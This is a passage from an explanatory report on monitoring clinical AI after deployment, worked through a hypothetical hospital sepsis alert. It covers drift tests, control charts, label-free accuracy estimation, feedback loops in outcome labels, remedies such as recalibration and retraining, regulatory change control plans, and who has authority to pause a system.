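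Al-Horani and Tadesse propose that hospitals investigate when the index exceeds 0.1 and retrain when it exceeds 0.2, adjusting both levels to local conditions. On the six wards, more than a third of stable inputs would exceed 0.1 each week. If the system had 15 inputs, at least one would exceed 0.2 in roughly a third of weeks. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, found similar false alarms in daily batches drawn from an unchanging dataset with 14 inputs. The index raised an alarm on all 30 days when each batch had 50 records, but on fewer than two when each had 200.

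Potgieter and colleagues suggest first deciding how far any bin may move, such as 5 percentage points, and then setting an alarm level that accounts for the number of patients. This works better for a hospital because managers can relate a 5-point change to the nurses' workload.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test needs no bins. If F(x) is the share of patients whose value is x or lower, the test finds the largest gap between the old and new shares:

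D = max |F_new(x) − F_old(x)|

Suppose 70% of patients used to be 75 or younger, 60% are now, and the gap is no larger at any other age. D is then 0.10. When the reference set is much larger than the new sample of n patients, D is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about 1.36/√n. A gap of 0.10 therefore becomes significant with about 185 new patients, or two weeks' worth on the six wards.

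Both methods examine one input at a time. If fever stopped going with a fast pulse, but the overall spread of temperatures and pulses stayed the same, neither would detect it. A kernel two-sample test can, because it compares whole patients. It uses a similarity score, k, which is 1 for two identical patients and close to 0 for very different ones. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is

MMD² = average k within the old group + average k within the new group − 2 × average k between the groups

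If both groups come from the same population, patients are about as similar between groups as within them, and the result is close to zero. To see whether a larger value could be due to chance, testers mix the two groups and redivide them at random, perhaps 999 times. If nine of the random divisions give a value at least as large as the original one, the p-value is (9 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 1%.

A test that checks all variables together can fail to detect a change in just one. In Singh's experiments, the kernel test with its default settings almost never detected a shift in age alone, whereas the KS test detected the largest of these shifts on up to 90% of days. A hospital could reasonably run both tests.

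### False alarms from many tests

If the hospital runs a KS test on each of 15 inputs every week at the 5% level, it should expect 15 × 52 × 0.05, or 39, false alarms a year even if nothing changes. After that many false alarms, staff will probably stop investigating new ones.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, here to 0.33%, which cuts the false alarms to between two and three a year. It also makes the tests less sensitive. With 96 patients a week, the gap D would have to reach 0.18 instead of 0.14 to set off an alarm. The hospital could instead keep the 5% level and act only when the same input raises an alarm two weeks in a row. That would produce about two false alarms a year but would delay detection of a real change by at least a week.

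### Do input alarms predict a loss of accuracy?

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) used COVID-19 as a natural test of drift detection. The study covered 239,235 chest X-rays from a three-site hospital system in Ontario and used a model that detects 14 conditions. A detector that combined features of the images with the model's outputs flagged the first wave after some delay, but the model's average AUROC hardly changed.

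When the researchers altered the mix of patients from different sites, the overall measures changed by less than 3%, but results for individual conditions varied more, so the average may have hidden changes in some conditions. Detection also required many images. With samples of 500, even a large rise in the share of male patients never set off the alarm, and with samples of 4,000, the share had to rise by 40% to set it off.

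*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) showed more directly that a detectable change need not be harmful. A neural network turns an X-ray into a long list of internal numbers, and its last step converts these into outputs. The researchers altered the internal numbers of two networks in directions that the last step ignores, so no output changed. A monitor of the internal numbers raised an alarm in all six such tests, while a monitor of the outputs raised none. Across 30 ordinary changes to the images, such as blur and rotation, the internal monitor raised an alarm in 97% of tests and the output monitor in 52%.

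They also tested which signal best predicted the damage from a new kind of change. The shift in the average probability best predicted damage to the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes, with less than half the error of guessing the average damage. For losses in AUROC, the same signal did worse than guessing, and the internal monitor did best. The two networks ranked patients poorly, with AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.71, but two better networks gave the same result when the internal numbers changed and the outputs did not. A hospital therefore has to decide which kind of damage it most wants to detect before it picks a monitor.

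Some alarms do coincide with real losses in performance. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, monitored a model that predicted deaths within two weeks, using records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Their detector compared the model's outputs across periods. It raised no alarm when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test, which measures heart damage, but it raised alarms when another hospital began ordering fewer of two other blood tests, BNP and D-dimer, and the model's AUROC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease. A change in how often doctors order a test may therefore affect a model more than a change in how the laboratory performs it. But the researchers examined many small patient groups, so chance may explain some of the individual losses.

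In *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support*, a narrow system that checks feeding tubes on X-rays ranked images less well after every change the researchers introduced. A KS test on its scores clearly detected when the images came from another manufacturer's machines or from much younger or older patients. These were sudden, large changes, which are the easiest to detect. In *Unsupervised Data Drift Monitoring for Deployed Deepfake Speech Detectors* (2026), a monitor for systems that recognise faked voices stopped many recordings from unfamiliar sources but also a noticeable share from familiar ones.

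Monitors can also miss a real change, and this failure is easy to produce. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) weakened the link between one input and the outcome in 20 steps without changing the inputs. As expected, standard monitors raised only a few alarms, which were noise and unrelated to the size of the change.

A drift detector that raises many correct alarms may still not improve a model's predictions. *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?* (2026) reports tests of 29 combinations of model and detector on data streams. More correct alarms went with significantly more prediction errors in 12 combinations, and with fewer errors in only two. An input alarm is a good reason to check some recent outcomes early, but regular checks are still needed when there is no alarm.

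### Control charts, CUSUM and adaptive windows

A model's output scores indicate harm more directly than its inputs do. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) found that AUROC fell when the model's confidence fell and otherwise held steady. The hospital can track the model's scores on a control chart, which plots a weekly figure with limits three standard errors above and below its normal level.

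At launch, the alert flags 30% of patients. With 96 patients a week, the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7/96), or 4.7 percentage points, so the limits are 16% and 44%. If the true rate rises to 36%, the weekly rate will cross the upper limit only about one week in 20, so the hospital will wait about 20 weeks on average for an alarm.

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, is faster because it adds up small excesses:

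S = max(0, last week's S + this week's rate − 33)

The 33 is halfway between the normal rate of 30% and the rate of 36% that the hospital wants to detect. Suppose the chart raises an alarm when S exceeds 19.

| Week | Patients flagged | S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 0 |
| 2 | 37% | 4 |
| 3 | 35% | 6 |
| 4 | 39% | 12 |
| 5 | 36% | 15 |
| 6 | 38% | 20 (alarm) |

No weekly rate came near 44%. At a true rate of 36%, this chart takes about seven weeks on average to raise an alarm. If the rate stays at 30%, either chart will falsely signal a rise less than once a decade.

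The alert rate should rise if the wards admit sicker patients, so a plain chart can flag a correct response as drift. A risk-adjusted CUSUM compares each output with the probability, p, of a positive output for someone of that patient's age and sex. To detect a doubling of the odds, it adds ln[2/(1 + p)] for each positive output and ln[1/(1 + p)] for each negative one. A positive output adds 0.60 when p is 10% but only 0.29 when p is 50%, because it was more likely to begin with.

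An average can also hide two changes that cancel out. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a bank whose customers shift towards lower risk on one characteristic and higher risk on another. The average predicted risk stays the same, so an analyst who checks only the average will wrongly conclude that the customers have not changed.

Control charts compare new data with a fixed normal level, but adaptive-window methods choose their own reference period. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, list ADWIN among the standard ones. The program keeps a window of n recent values and tries splitting it into an older part with n₀ values and a newer part with n₁. It drops the older part if the two averages differ by more than

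ε = √[ln(4n/δ)/(2m)], where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

and δ sets the tolerated risk of a false alarm. With δ at 5% and 500 patients in each part, the alert rate would have to change by 15 percentage points. With 5,000 in each part, a change of 5 points would be enough, but the six wards need two years to admit that many patients. Adaptive windows are better suited to a bank or website with thousands of cases a day.

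### Estimating accuracy without labels

A model's predicted probabilities can be used to estimate its accuracy. In *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence*, Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues (2025) add up the probabilities of the flagged patients to estimate the number of true positives, and those of the unflagged patients to estimate the number of missed cases. These estimates are correct on average as long as the model is calibrated.

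The sepsis score was poorly calibrated. For the 300 patients it flagged in the earlier example, its probabilities add up to 130 true positives, but there were only 86. Replacing those probabilities with the observed rates of 50% and 18% corrects the estimate, but it would be wrong again if sepsis became half as common.

| Situation | Estimated positive predictive value | True value |
|---|---|---|
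| Original probabilities | 43% | 29% |
| Corrected probabilities | 29% | 29% |
| Corrected probabilities, after sepsis halves | 27% | 16% |

In the last row, nearly half of the correct share of alerts has disappeared, and the estimate has barely moved.

Other methods use labelled cases from before launch to correct for poor calibration. The difference-of-confidences method takes the model's accuracy on those cases and subtracts any fall in its average confidence since then. If accuracy was 90% and average confidence has dropped from 88% to 84%, the estimate is 86%. Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, instead find the confidence level that 90% of the old cases exceeded, to match the 90% accuracy, and use the share of new cases above that level as the estimate. They prove that, in general, estimating accuracy without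 labels is as hard as finding the best possible predictor, so every such method relies on an assumption about what has changed.

Tests on X-rays show that accuracy estimates become less reliable when the assumption is wrong. Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025), in *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*, compared several estimation methods on images from three sources. The estimates were off by an average of 0.7 percentage points on images from a model's own source and by about 5 points on images from the others. They then trained a model on images in which white bars usually accompanied disease, and tested it on images where they did not. The estimates fell, but by less than the model's actual accuracy. When they changed how common the disease was, every method performed poorly. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine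 Learning Models* (2026) adds that confidence-based methods are less reliable when one outcome is rare, which is normal in medicine.

A newer method, PAPE, gives more weight to old labelled cases that resemble the current ones, then recalibrates the model on them. Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues developed it in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (2025) because drift alarms are a poor guide to performance. Kivimäki's slides on the method, *Confidence-based monitoring* (2025), report that it gave the best performance estimates in more than 900 tests on US census data. PAPE offers no guarantee if the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, or if new cases lie outside the range of the old ones. If the hospital began admitting children, for example, its adult records could not represent them. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026)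 notes that population changes and data faults can also happen together, and reweighting can correct for an older patient population but not for a thermometer that has started to read too high.

### Staff overrides and the FAMOS simulation

The hospital can also record how often nurses reject an alert. A rising rate may mean that the alerts have become worse. A falling rate is harder to interpret, because nurses might have learned to trust a good system or stopped checking its alerts.

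In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) simulated a service that monitors inputs, outputs and overrides at several sites. They ran two commercial chest X-ray systems on old images at two NHS trusts, 898 at one and 564 at the other. Each trust processed its own images and shared only summary figures, so a central team could monitor both sites without receiving patients' data. Newton's Tree, which makes the platform, employs some of the researchers.

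The input monitor flagged 78 of the 898 images at the first site, and most had real problems, such as a badly positioned patient. The number flagged means little because the researchers set the threshold using the same images. They put it slightly above the level that a tenth of the images exceeded, so the monitor was bound to flag almost a tenth.

To monitor outputs, the study used a risk-adjusted CUSUM chart for each finding that the two systems could report. Four charts signalled drift. Each chart had about a 5% chance of a false alarm, with no correction for the number of charts, so 80 charts would produce about four false alarms on average. The study had no confirmed diagnoses, so nobody could check whether the four signals were real.

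In a study of overrides, four readers at each site accepted or rejected the AI systems' findings on 180 images over ten sessions. Acceptance did not rise among the experienced radiographers at the first site, but among the trainee radiologists at the second, the fitted rate rose from about 71% in the first session to 83% in the tenth. The change was probably in the readers, because the AI systems had stayed the same, although differences in image difficulty could also have contributed. No individual reader's chart crossed its limits.

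FAMOS showed that shared monitoring is technically possible, but not that the service detects harmful drift. Results appeared on the dashboard about 20 seconds after an image arrived. The researchers lost the second site's input and output results because the platform deleted raw data after 30 days, before they had extracted that site's data. A hospital should keep its monitoring records for longer than its labels take to arrive.

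### How long a narrow system takes to reveal a problem

Once labels arrive, the hospital can measure performance directly. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) gives the basic rule of raising an alarm when a measure falls more than a set tolerance below its pre-launch value. It is hard to collect enough cases to be sure that performance has fallen.

Suppose a system's sensitivity drops from 80% to 70%. For a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the number of true cases needed is

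n = [1.645 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3)]²/(0.8 − 0.7)²

or about 110. If the system sees 100 patients a week and 5% have the condition, that takes 22 weeks. By then it will have missed about 11 more patients than it would have at its old sensitivity. The sepsis alert, with nearly ten cases a week, would need about 11 weeks.

| Patients monitored | True cases a week | Time to collect 110 |
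|---|---|---|
| One site, 100 patients a week | 5 | 22 weeks |
| A minority that makes up a tenth of them | 0.5 | More than 4 years |
| Ten such sites together | 50 | About 2 weeks |

Narrowing a system's scope lengthens this delay in proportion. The site would need 44 weeks to notice the same fall if it restricted the system to half of its patients.

Sharing results across sites speeds up detection only for problems that affect them all, such as a faulty update from the vendor. If sensitivity falls from 80% to 70% at one of ten sites, the combined figure falls only to 79%. Detecting that smaller drop would take about 10,000 cases, or nearly four years, whereas the affected site could detect its own problem in 22 weeks. Each site therefore needs its own chart as well as the shared one.

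*TRIAGE*, a framework for evaluating clinical AI, warns that the same dilution can hide harm to a minority. Waiting four years for labels to reveal that harm is unrealistic. The hospital can get earlier warning by charting missing inputs, alert rates and overrides separately for each group, because every patient adds data on missing inputs and alert rates, and every alert adds data on overrides. If one of those charts changes, clinicians can review that group's recent records without waiting for 110 cases.

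### Outcomes that the alerts have changed

Labels are the best evidence of accuracy, but a system in use can alter them. Al-Horani and Tadesse describe a feedback loop in which a sepsis warning leads doctors to intervene, and the intervention changes the data that later models learn from.

In the earlier example, the alert flagged 86 of 100 patients with sepsis and missed 14. If early treatment stops 20 of the 86 from becoming ill enough to meet the hospital's definition of sepsis, the records will count those 20 useful alerts as false alarms. If doctors, reassured by the lack of an alert, never diagnose half of the 14 missed cases, the records will show only 7 misses.

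| What happens | Recorded cases with an alert | Recorded cases without one | Measured sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors record every case | 86 | 14 | 86% |
| Treatment prevents 20 flagged cases | 66 | 14 | 83% |
| Doctors overlook half of the missed cases | 86 | 7 | 92% |
| Both | 66 | 7 | 90% |

The model is identical in every row. If nurses gradually became better at responding to alerts, the model's measured sensitivity and positive predictive value would fall, and the hospital might conclude that the model was decaying. A model trained on the new records could then learn to rate patients with these warning signs as low risk, just as an earlier model learned to associate asthma with lower risk in people with pneumonia.

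The blind review of random records described earlier can find some of the overlooked cases, but it is slow. Only 2% of the patients without an alert had sepsis, so reviewing 350 of their records would find about seven cases. Reviewers can save time by sampling more heavily from records with scores just below the threshold and then weighting the results to match all patients.

Prevented cases are harder to identify, since no record shows what would have happened without treatment. The hospital could withhold alerts at random for some patients whose scores are close to the threshold, where the benefit of an alert is least certain, and compare them with similar patients whose alerts were sent. This trial would need ethical approval and would measure accuracy only near the threshold.

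## Responding when performance falls

When monitoring suggests that the sepsis alert has got worse, the hypothetical hospital has to confirm the problem, find the cause, limit the harm, choose a remedy, retest the system and return it to use. The order is flexible, and if a fault may already be hurting patients, the hospital should limit the harm before it knows the cause.

Suppose the share of patients with an alert rises from 30% to 40%. Clinicians review 60 recent alerts and find sepsis in 10 of them. At launch, 29% of alerts were correct, which would be about 17 out of 60. If that rate had not changed, clinicians would find 10 or fewer only about 2% of the time, so the share of correct alerts has probably fallen.

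When and where performance falls can help the hospital find the cause. A sudden change on one ward suggests new equipment or software there, while a gradual change on every ward suggests different patients or treatments. The hospital can also run stored inputs from launch week through the current system and compare the new scores with the originals. If they differ, someone has changed the software. If they match, the hospital should look at the incoming data and the patients.

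### When to pause the alert

Pausing an alert removes any benefit it provides. By the earlier estimates, the six wards would have 3.9 serious harms a year with the alert and 10 without it, if staff working alone recognise 20% of cases late. Pausing a working alert for a month would therefore lead to about 0.5 more serious harms on average. On the same figures, the alert does more harm than good only if it misses nearly 60% of sepsis cases (instead of 14%), or if staff ignore nearly 60% of its correct alerts (instead of 10%).

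Staff are more likely to ignore alerts when there are suddenly too many. When COVID-19 reached the 24 American hospitals described earlier, the share of patients with a sepsis alert jumped from 9% to 21%. The hospitals had roughly 3,500 fewer patients a day, but even if none of those patients would have set off an alert, their absence would have raised the share only to 14%. The rest of the rise came from 410 additional patients a day with alerts.

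Those patients may have been sicker, in which case the alerts were useful and the wards needed more nurses, or the model may have misclassified COVID-19 as sepsis and needed retraining. Only accurate labels of which patients had sepsis could settle this, and doctors were still learning to recognise COVID-19. The University of Michigan's decision to pause its alerts was defensible, because nurses who cannot keep up will miss correct alerts too.

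A hospital has options between a full pause and no action. In the example of 1,000 patients, raising the threshold from 30% to 70% would cut the alerts by two-thirds and still catch half of the sepsis cases. If the hospital pauses the alert, it should keep the system scoring patients silently so that it has recent results to test.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

| Remedy | When it suits | Main limit |
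|---|---|---|
| Repair the data feed | Inputs are missing, late or on the wrong scale | Cannot help if the patients or the disease have changed |
| Move the threshold | Staff have too many alerts, or the system misses too many cases | Trades one kind of error for the other |
| Recalibrate | The outcome has become rarer or more common (label shift) | Does not improve ranking |
| Retrain | The relation between inputs and outcome has changed (concept drift) | Needs many recent, reliable labels |
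| Narrow the scope | New kinds of patient have arrived whom the model scores badly (covariate shift) | Leaves those patients without the system |
| Withdraw | The label was wrong, or staff do at least as well alone | Staff need another way to find cases |

The hospital should check the data feed first. If a new thermometer reads too high and the hospital retrains the model on its readings, the model will adapt to the fault. When someone later fixes the thermometer, the scores will be wrong again.

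Recalibration adjusts a model's stated probabilities without changing the model itself. A common method fits the calibration line described earlier to recent outcomes, then replaces each stated risk with the one on the line. For the 1,000 invented patients, the best-fitting line has an intercept of −0.77 and a slope of 0.96. A score of 30% has log-odds of −0.85, so the new log-odds are −0.77 + 0.96 × (−0.85), or about −1.59, which corresponds to a risk of 17%. If sepsis later falls from 10% to 5% of patients and patients otherwise look the same, the hospital can multiply every patient's odds by (5/95)/(10/90), or 0.47.

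| Original score | Recalibrated | Observed frequency | Adjusted after sepsis halves | New observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 51% | 50% | 33% | 32% |
| 30% | 17% | 18% | 9% | 9% |
| 4% | 2% | 2% | 1% | 1% |

The original scores implied 158 cases of sepsis, and the recalibrated ones imply 100, the correct number. But if the hospital left its threshold at 30%, the middle group would no longer get alerts and sensitivity would drop from 86% to 50%, so the threshold has to change with the scores. If a missed case is nine times as bad as a needless alert, as assumed earlier, an alert is worthwhile above a probability of 10%. The middle group should then keep its alerts after the first adjustment and lose them after the second.

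If nurses see the alerts but not the probabilities, recalibrating every score with one formula has the same effect as moving the threshold. Neither change can help if the system has started to rank patients badly.

Recalibration also needs enough cases. If it used one month of data from the six wards, which includes 42 sepsis cases, chance alone could make the recalibrated odds wrong by a factor of about 1.4. Using three months of data would reduce this factor to 1.2, but it would still be 1.8 for a minority that makes up a tenth of the patients. Recalibrating separately for a small group can therefore add more error than it removes.

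### Four policies for a credit model

Good evidence on remedies in live medical systems is scarce. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, found little mature evidence from systems in routine care. One of the more detailed comparisons of remedies comes from lending. Rahman and Tabassum used a dataset of 1.35 million loans. They trained a model on loans issued before 2010 to predict default from ten inputs, then simulated four ways of maintaining it from 2010 to 2018.

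The study compared four policies. The first left the model unchanged, the second recalibrated it every year, and the third retrained it every year on the latest three years of loans. The fourth acted only when the inputs had drifted far enough. After moderate drift, it recalibrated the model if calibration was poor. After severe drift, it retrained the model, and also recalibrated it if ranking or calibration was poor. Only the fourth policy could combine retraining with recalibration, so the study has no separate result for the combination.

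| Policy | Average AUROC | Average calibration error | Average yearly change | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0.608 | 3.5 points | 0.032 | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 2.6 points | 0.042 | 9 |
| Retrain every year | 0.661 | 2.5 points | 0.031 | 45 |
| Update when drift is large enough | 0.641 | 3.2 points | 0.029 | 12 |

The calibration error is the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed default rates. The yearly change is the sum of the absolute changes in AUROC and calibration error. Retraining costs 5 arbitrary units and recalibration costs 1.

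As expected, recalibration improved the probabilities but not the ranking. Retraining improved both. The selective policy retrained the model once in nine years and achieved about 60% of yearly retraining's improvement in AUROC. Its two recalibrations and one retraining should add up to 7 units, so the stated total of 12 seems to include the model's initial training, which the totals for the first two policies leave out.

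Rahman and Tabassum emphasise that the selective policy had the smallest yearly changes. This is a weak reason to prefer it, because the measure counts improvement as instability and a consistently wrong model scores well. The differences in yearly change could also be due to chance. A version with one fewer recalibration had a lower calibration error, 2.6 points instead of 3.2.

The selective policy also benefited from hindsight, because Rahman and Tabassum chose its trigger levels by trying 69 combinations on the same nine years. All the policies with updates used the outcomes of one year's loans to score the next year's, although a loan issued in December can hardly have defaulted by January. A real bank would have to use outcomes from older loans. The study still supports retraining when ranking has declined, but a hospital would need its own backtest to find the right frequency.

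### How retraining can go wrong

Retraining can remove useful alerts. In the middle group of the sepsis example, 18% of patients develop sepsis, above the 10% threshold. Suppose the alerts lead to early treatment that prevents half of those cases. The records then show a rate of 9%, and a model retrained on them stops flagging the group. Without alerts, the rate returns to 18%, and the next retraining brings the alerts back. The hospital can avoid this cycle by training on records from before the launch or from a silent run, if these are recent enough. Otherwise, it needs to record which patients had alerts and what treatment followed, so that analysts can try to adjust for the effect of the alerts.

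An update can also improve the average while harming a minority. A retrained model might catch 84% of sepsis cases overall, up from 80%, but only 70% of cases among a tenth of the patients, down from 80%. Tan and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, showed that extra training data can reduce accuracy for some ethnic groups even when it comes from the same hospital. Rahman and Tabassum did not report results by group, so readers cannot tell whether retraining helped all groups equally.

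Finally, updating a model during a temporary shock can make it less accurate once the shock ends. Suppose the hospital recalibrates the alert during a winter outbreak, when 20% of patients have sepsis instead of the usual 10%. After the outbreak, a patient with a real risk of 10% would get a score of 20%. Retraining the model only on those months could do more lasting damage, because it might learn relations between symptoms and sepsis that held only during the outbreak. A threshold change with an end date is easier to reverse. If the outbreak conditions last, the hospital can retrain the model on the new and older records together.

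### Approving changes in advance

In the United States, the maker of a medical device must generally apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Applying again could delay a remedy for drift. A predetermined change control plan lets the maker get certain future changes approved as part of the original application.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that the maker submit three documents. The first describes each planned change. The second explains how the maker will develop and test it, and what results it must achieve. The third assesses the benefits and risks. If a change is in the plan and passes its tests, the maker can release it without a new application. The maker will probably need a new application if a change is not in the plan or is not carried out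 as the plan specifies. The FDA's updated guidance (2025) keeps this approach.

A change control plan can cover retraining on new data, adding inputs and making the device compatible with other software, according to the paper *Predetermined Change Control Plans*. It can also allow changes that differ from one place to another, so a maker could plan to recalibrate a sepsis alert separately for each hospital. The FDA recommends that makers warn users in the labelling that updates may change a device's performance, inputs or use. A hospital should repeat its own tests after such an update.

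Fibresolve, which helps doctors diagnose a scarring lung disease from CT scans, has a fallback plan. Its first version used only the scan, while the second also uses age, sex and lung capacity. If those details are missing, the system uses the first version. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes Fibresolve.

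Sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6%, and specificity from 86.6% to 88.0%. Either gain could be due to chance, but the plan did not require an improvement. The new version had to meet the original's targets for overall sensitivity and specificity, and the maker had to rule out a drop of 10 percentage points or more from the original's performance. The 95% interval for the change in sensitivity ran from −1.2 to 9.1 points, so even its lower end was well above a 10-point drop. Testing both versions on the same patients makes such a comparison more precise, because differences between patients cannot favour either version.

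A 10-point margin is wide for a system that finds only 41% of cases. The researchers also checked results by age, sex and other characteristics, but described these checks as exploratory. The scans date from 2005 to 2018, so although the test helps protect against a bad update, it doesn't show whether either version has drifted since. A hospital would still need to compare both versions on its current patients.

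The EU's AI Act has a similar exception for changes that the provider defined at the initial assessment, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how detailed the definition must be. The European Commission has also proposed adding such plans to the EU's medical device rules. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* points out that they would cover only changes the maker can anticipate. For example, a maker can plan for sepsis becoming rarer, but it could hardly have specified in 2019 how to retrain a model for COVID-19.

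### Who may stop the system

Fixing a problem also requires someone with the time to look for it and the authority to act. For *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (2025), Owens, Griffen and Damaraju interviewed 21 clinicians, computer scientists, hospital data specialists and legal experts. Nearly all knew that models can deteriorate, but most of their institutions checked their models only informally. One interviewee described a laboratory system that produced wrong results for six months before a researcher happened to notice.

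When Owens and colleagues asked who should be responsible for monitoring, the experts were often unsure. A machine learning researcher doubted that it was a researcher's job and thought hospital IT teams were too busy with old software. A legal expert compared relying on doctors to catch every error with a football team that sends "everybody off the field except the goalie". Owens and colleagues also suggest that hospitals have an incentive not to look for problems, since they may not be liable for harms they never knew about. The interviews make this plausible but cannot establish motives. They also cannot show how common the problem is, because there were only 21 participants, all involved in academic research.

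*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment* cites a national sample in which 58.1% of US hospitals monitored their AI systems after launch in 2024, although most of those had no continuous drift detection. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI. Nearly all the studies involved doctors during development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch.

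Yesil concludes that human oversight "vanishes" when the software goes live. This overstates the finding, because a study may end at launch or not describe what happened next. Even if the 12 were a random sample and their reports were complete, up to 22% of all deployments could have had formal oversight. The finding is also compatible with the national figure, since a hospital can monitor a system through its IT department without involving clinicians. Guidance may be part of the problem, as Evans (2026) found that none of the frameworks in another review suggested involving health professionals in monitoring after launch.

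Several organisations have tried to divide the responsibility. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that the American Medical Association has assigned separate duties to doctors, developers and health-care organisations. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* recommends that each system have a named clinical owner and that the hospital keep its own record of the version in use, even if the vendor supplies the updates. One expert interviewed by Owens and colleagues proposed copying the US rules for hospital laboratories, which require each laboratory to have a director who is responsible for its tests. This seems the most practical model, because a director can delegate the work but remains accountable for it.

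The FDA has begun to look for better ways to monitor devices after launch. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that Marcus Schabacker, chief executive of ECRI, announced an FDA contract on 18 November. ECRI, a nonprofit that collects reports of problems with medical devices, will help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in real-world use and is looking for hospitals to take part. Schabacker gave no timetable or contract value. ECRI has also started to receive reports of AI problems through its existing network.

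Schabacker advised hospitals to decide before launch who has authority to intervene. Health Data Management separates this authority into the power to override one output, to suspend the system across a unit, and to declare it safe to use again. The invented hospital could let any nurse override an alert and let the senior nurse on duty suspend alerts on a ward. Only the system's owner should be able to restart them, after an independent tester confirms that the fix works. The owner also needs a deputy who can decide to withdraw the system, as Amsterdam's head of social affairs did with Smart Check.

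Someone with the authority to suspend the system has to be available at all hours. If only the owner could do it, an alert that developed a fault at six on a Friday evening might keep running until nine on Monday morning. About 36 new patients would arrive on the six wards in that time.
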